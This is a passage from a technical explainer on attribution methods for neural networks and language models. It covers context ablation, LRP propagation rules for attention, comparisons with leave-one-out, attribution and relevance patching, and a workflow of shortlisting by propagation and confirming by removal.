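Despite the theorem, a complete score still correctly describes a contribution relative to its baseline, and in a linear model the scores also reveal the slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient can distinguish a sensitive output from an insensitive one without error.

For larger changes, one can run the predictor on the changed inputs. Suppose that the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with n runs that never raises a false alarm and has

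sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, because the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features. If two maps disagree about whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, changing the watermark and rerunning the predictor is therefore better than choosing between the maps.

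### What to report with a map

Many of these checks are impossible if a paper prints only a heatmap. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items to report:

1. the model, the input and the output explained
2. the feature units, and any smoothing, rescaling or removal of signs before display
3. the baseline or background data
4. the value function, or how the method alters inputs
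5. the path from the baseline, or how the method samples subsets
6. which properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error
8. the result of a randomization test
9. at least one measure of accuracy and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case, such as correlated features

The first four items correspond to the first four steps of the diagnosis, and the seventh lets readers judge sampling error. None of the ten items explicitly includes the propagation rule, although an LRP or DeepLIFT map cannot be reproduced without it. If someone will retrain the network, Nguyen and colleagues' results are a good reason to report how well maps from different training runs agree.

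## Applying both approaches to language models

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates a response by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again. The methods described so far also apply to language models, but using them requires deciding what counts as a feature, how to turn a long response into one number, and how to propagate scores through layers that multiply activations together.

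### Features, outputs and attention

The features can be tokens, sentences, documents or turns in a conversation. Single tokens have the same drawback as single pixels, since removing one from a long prompt often changes the output very little.

The output to be explained is usually the probability of a fixed response. The model first writes a response to the full prompt. One then removes part of the prompt and measures how probable the same response is. A response with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and software works with the logarithm to avoid tiny numbers. To explain a single wrong token, one can instead use its logit minus the logit of the right token.

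Most language models are *transformers*, which move information between tokens through *attention*. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares one token's query q with the key k_i of each token i it can read from, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values v_i:

z_i = q·k_i / √d

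a = softmax(z)

o = Σ a_i·v_i

Here d is the length of the query. If two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 5 and 10, the output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

The choice of replacement matters even more for attention than for images. Setting the first token's value to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2. Hiding that token with an *attention mask*, which forces its weight to 0, raises the output from 6 to 10, because the second token gets all the attention. The first token's leave-one-out score is therefore 4 when its value is set to 0 and −4 when it is masked.

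### Ablating the context

ContextCite (2024) applies subset sampling to the text in a prompt. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe it as learning a surrogate, a simple model that predicts how the response changes when sources are present or absent. The procedure resembles LIME's:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences.
2. Let the model respond to the full context, and keep that response fixed.
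3. Remove random subsets of the sources and compute the response's probability p for each shortened context.
4. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the logit of p from the sources that were present.

The fit minimises

Σ [ w0 + Σ w_i·m_i − logit(p) ]² + λ·Σ |w_i|

where m_i is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing. The outer sum runs over the shortened contexts. The weights w_i are the attribution scores, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. This suits text because a response often depends on only a few sources.

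Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit is 4 if at least one is present and −2 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. A linear fit to all four subsets, without the penalty, gives each a score of 3, so ablating subsets reveals evidence that leave-one-out misses.

Each shortened context takes only one forward pass, because the response is already written and the network can compute the probabilities of all its tokens at once. A hundred ablations therefore take a hundred passes, and each pass is slow if the prompt is long.

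Later methods are designed to avoid these passes. AT2 (2025) uses ablations in advance to learn how much each attention head, one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer, should count. It then scores new prompts from their attention weights. Tang and colleagues note that it needs a separately trained probe for each model architecture. AttriBoT (2025) estimates leave-one-out scores with shortcuts such as reusing stored calculations, scoring text hierarchically and using another model as a proxy. These shortcuts are fast, but Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that their accuracy isn't guaranteed.

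In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues gave a method with such a guarantee. They let each chunk of text be partly removed, with w_i running from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed), by gradually masking its attention. Near the full prompt, the response's log-probability is roughly

φ(w) ≈ φ(0) + Σ b_i·w_i + Σ T_ij·w_i·w_j

Removing chunk i alone changes this by b_i + T_ii. One backward pass gives the slope b_i for every chunk, but finding the T_ii terms directly would take a separate calculation for each chunk.

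Random numbers get around this. Give each chunk a random sign r_i, either +1 or −1. A single derivative calculation in the direction r gives Σ_j T_ij·r_j for every chunk at once. Multiplying the result for chunk i by r_i gives

T_ii + Σ T_ij·r_i·r_j, summed over the other chunks j

The products r_i·r_j are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the second term averages to zero over repeated draws, leaving T_ii. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers instead of signs, which lets them estimate higher-order terms in the same way.

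Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within about ε using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls, however long the prompt is. They also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kind of calls can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on *stability*, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes several orders of derivatives.

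Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short chunks of text, one of which answered the question. The terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from a simpler sketch with the same number of calls. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that removing the 12 chunks one by one might be faster. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a prompt with thousands of chunks, where the savings would matter.

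### Responses that rest on earlier responses

In a conversation, scoring all the earlier turns in one pass can rank the wrong turn first, and better estimates won't solve this. Tang and colleagues give the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" in turn 28. One-pass scoring ranks turn 27 first, although that turn only confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The claim comes from turn 24, where the assistant combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record from turn 9.

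The assistant had already worked the original facts into its own earlier text, so the final response depended on them only indirectly. Tang and colleagues call this *provenance collapse*. Their system, Tokengeist, scores the turns before the response, then does the same for each high-scoring assistant turn until it reaches something the user wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it moves on to the assistant turn that called the tool.

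On the TauBench conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two methods based on attention weights. One limitation is that language models wrote the reference answers, although people reviewed a sample. Another is that the conversations came from GPT-4.1 but smaller open models did the attribution, so the scores describe what the smaller models use when they read the transcript and aren't direct evidence about GPT-4.1's own calculation.

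### Two propagation rules for attention

To propagate scores through attention, LRP needs a rule for the product of the weight a_i and the value v_i. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values:

R(v_i) = (a_i·v_i / o) · R(o)

AttnLRP divides each share equally between the two factors:

R(v_i) = R(a_i) = (a_i·v_i / 2o) · R(o)

It then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the attention logits,

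R(z_i) = z_i · [ R(a_i) − a_i · Σ_j R(a_j) ]

and divides the result equally between the query and the key. Both methods usually add a small ε to the denominator, as LRP-ε does.

In the example with values 5 and 10, let the output's relevance be 6. CP-LRP gives 4 to the first value and 2 to the second. AttnLRP gives 2 and 1 to the values and another 2 and 1 to the attention weights. The bracket in the softmax rule is then 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 for the first token and 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 for the second. The first is negative because that token's value of 5 is below the output of 6, so giving that token more attention would lower the output, an effect that CP-LRP does not capture.

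But the softmax rule also multiplies by the logit. Logits of 1.39 and 0 produce these attention weights and receive scores of −0.55 and 0. Adding 1 to both logits changes the scores to −0.95 and 0.40, even though the weights and the output stay the same. The softmax step here receives a total relevance of 3 and passes on −0.55, so it doesn't conserve relevance locally, although *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes AttnLRP's rules as doing so.

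CP-LRP's scores of 4 and 2 equal the leave-one-out scores for setting each value to zero. With an attention mask, the leave-one-out scores are −4 and 1. How well CP-LRP matches leave-one-out therefore depends partly on how one removes a token.

### How propagation compares with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, published in October 2025, tests both rules against removal. Its proof that AttnLRP is not implementation invariant takes only the function x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

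| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first order, the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1·x2, which is then split into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. The second order gives 12 to x1 and 6 each to x2 and x3. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in either order, because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero. Shapley values with a zero baseline give 8 to each factor.

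The same thing happens in a trained network. One experiment used a small attention model without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and compute the same function. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical maps for the two orders. AttnLRP's two maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients passed the invariance test, but its maps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

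A normal transformer has a softmax between the multiplications, so this test doesn't carry over directly. The researchers therefore compared the rules on BERT, a 12-layer transformer, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They calculated leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time with the attention mask. They also ran deletion tests, in which the output should be low if the most relevant tokens are deleted first and high if the least relevant are deleted first.

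| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: most relevant first | SST: least relevant first | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: most relevant first | IMDB: least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 |
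| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 |

CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST, a set of short reviews, but the two rules are nearly tied on the longer IMDB reviews. In the insertion and deletion tests, AttnLRP does better on SST when the most relevant tokens go first, and CP-LRP does better in the other three comparisons. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on such tests.

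Leave-one-out does worse than both rules when the most relevant tokens are removed first, probably because it underrates words that repeat each other's meaning, such as "awful" and "dreadful". On IMDB, the test also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scored single tokens. Close agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a good sign when the goal is to measure the effect of removing one token, and a weaker sign otherwise.

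The researchers also replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of the layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching all twelve. Switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current attention weights, whereas hiding a token is a large change. This is plausible, but switching to CP-LRP also removes the equal split between weights and values, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two changes raised the correlation.

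### Explaining benchmark failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) used AttnLRP in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study why small language models fail on standard benchmarks. They found the first wrong token in each response, chose a better alternative, and propagated the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the prompt. They kept only the cases in which substituting the alternative corrected the rest of the response, about a fifth of 926 failures.

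One prompt was a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The plain gradient gave its strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

The LRP maps look more sensible, and Tan and colleagues also tested them by removal. In 60 randomly chosen failures, they masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case and the gradient in 96.7%. The test confirms that the top tokens affected the model's choice, though masking them doesn't guarantee that the model then chooses the right token.

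Tan and colleagues consider the two LRP methods comparable on this evidence. This is compatible with CP-LRP's clear lead on SST, because a correlation with leave-one-out takes every token into account, whereas the masking test depends on the top few. The two evaluations also used different models and outputs.

The maps were less useful for mathematics. In one case the model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. Scores for the prompt can't show how the network calculated the power. A substantial share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance between layers.

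### Patching internal components

To find the parts of the network that carry out a calculation, one can score internal activations instead of tokens. *Activation patching* does this by removal. It needs two similar prompts, for example:

- "After Bob and Alice went to the shop, Bob gave a drink to"
- "After Alice and Bob went to the shop, Alice gave a drink to"

The right answers are "Alice" and "Bob". One runs the network on the first prompt, replaces a single component's activation with its activation from the second, and measures the change in the output L, such as the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob":

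effect = L(with a replaced by a′) − L(original)

This is leave-one-out for a component, with the second prompt as the baseline. It takes a new run for each component.

*Attribution patching* estimates the same effect from a slope:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the slopes for all the components. Attribution patching has the same weakness as gradient × input. Suppose x1 in the minimum network is an activation, and patching changes it from 5 to 0 while x2 stays at 3. The output falls from 3 to 0, but the slope with respect to x1 at (5, 3) is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change.

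*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an early test of attribution patching on the connections between components in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. The method also fails when the output measure is at its minimum on the original prompt, because every slope there is zero.

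The ranking was more useful than the sizes. Syed and colleagues compared the ranking with connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand for three tasks. Overall, it recovered those connections better than ACDC, a slower method based on activation patching, although a version of ACDC did better on one task.

### Better estimates

Relevance patching replaces the slope with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

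estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. It also fixes the factor that rescales activations between layers, which can make ordinary slopes misleading. It still requires only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimates were compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Bob and Alice, using eight models. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately, the correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The result is good evidence that relevance patching finds the important components in this task, but correlation ignores scale, so it is not good evidence that the method measures their effects accurately.

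In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the next term of the approximation:

corrected estimate = (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a + ½·(a′ − a)ᵀ·H·(a′ − a)

H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. If L = a² and a changes from 3 to 5, the slope at a = 3 is 6, so the estimated change in L is 2 × 6 = 12. The second-derivative term adds ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 16, which is the exact change.

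H has to describe the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of this part of the network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost unrelated. Corrections based only on the activation function gave errors above 750%.

The extra term can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each step. The table gives their average error for the five components (such as attention heads) with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

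| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The five-step correction removes most of the error for two of the models, but the one-step version more than doubles it for Pythia-410M. On the factual task, the error is still nearly half the range after five steps. The correction is also somewhat slower than attribution patching because it needs separate backward passes for each component.

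The theory assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't cover ReLUs. In the minimum network, the second derivatives at (5, 3) are 0, and the one-step estimate for x1 remains 0. Two steps, starting at 5 and 2.5, give −2.5, much closer to the true effect of −3.

Guided-AP, a correction from October 2026, uses measurements instead of derivatives. According to Zhang and Wang, who developed it with Minxing Zheng, it runs activation patching on a few components, learns the systematic errors in the estimates, and corrects the estimates for the components it hasn't measured.

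### Propagate to shortlist, remove to confirm

Propagation is cheap enough to score everything, and removal measures the effect that one wants to know. It makes sense to use them in that order:

1. Fix the output, the units and the kind of replacement.
2. Run one propagation method and rank the features or components by the size of their scores.
3. Remove each one on the shortlist separately and rerun the model, then remove them all together.
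4. Remove the remaining features in larger blocks to look for anything the shortlist missed.
5. Report the measured changes, and use the propagated scores only to explain how the shortlist came about.

The agent prompts that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 tokens, so leave-one-out would take 12,374 reruns. Checking a shortlist of 20 tokens takes 21 reruns, and removing the remaining tokens in blocks of about 100 takes another 124.

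Several of these studies already combine the two approaches. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the connections left after attribution patching worked better than attribution patching alone. Liaw and colleagues ranked the 12 texts by slope and measured the exact effect of the top one, which contained the answer, by removing it. They then used their random sketches.

The fourth step matters because checking only the shortlist can't reveal components that were left off it. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang's *reliability score*, which flags such cases, is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first estimate. In the example with L = a², it is 4/12 = 0.33. For the missed head it was 1.32, far above their suggested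 threshold of 0.3.

On Pythia-410M, flagging at that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Flagging can still save time. On GPT-2, correcting only the components above a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

Removing blocks one at a time can also miss a relevant block, because another block may state the same fact. To check for this, one can keep only the shortlisted sentences. If the response becomes much less probable, either the shortened prompt is too unusual for the model or other text matters too. Removing random subsets of sentences, as ContextCite does, can then help find that text.
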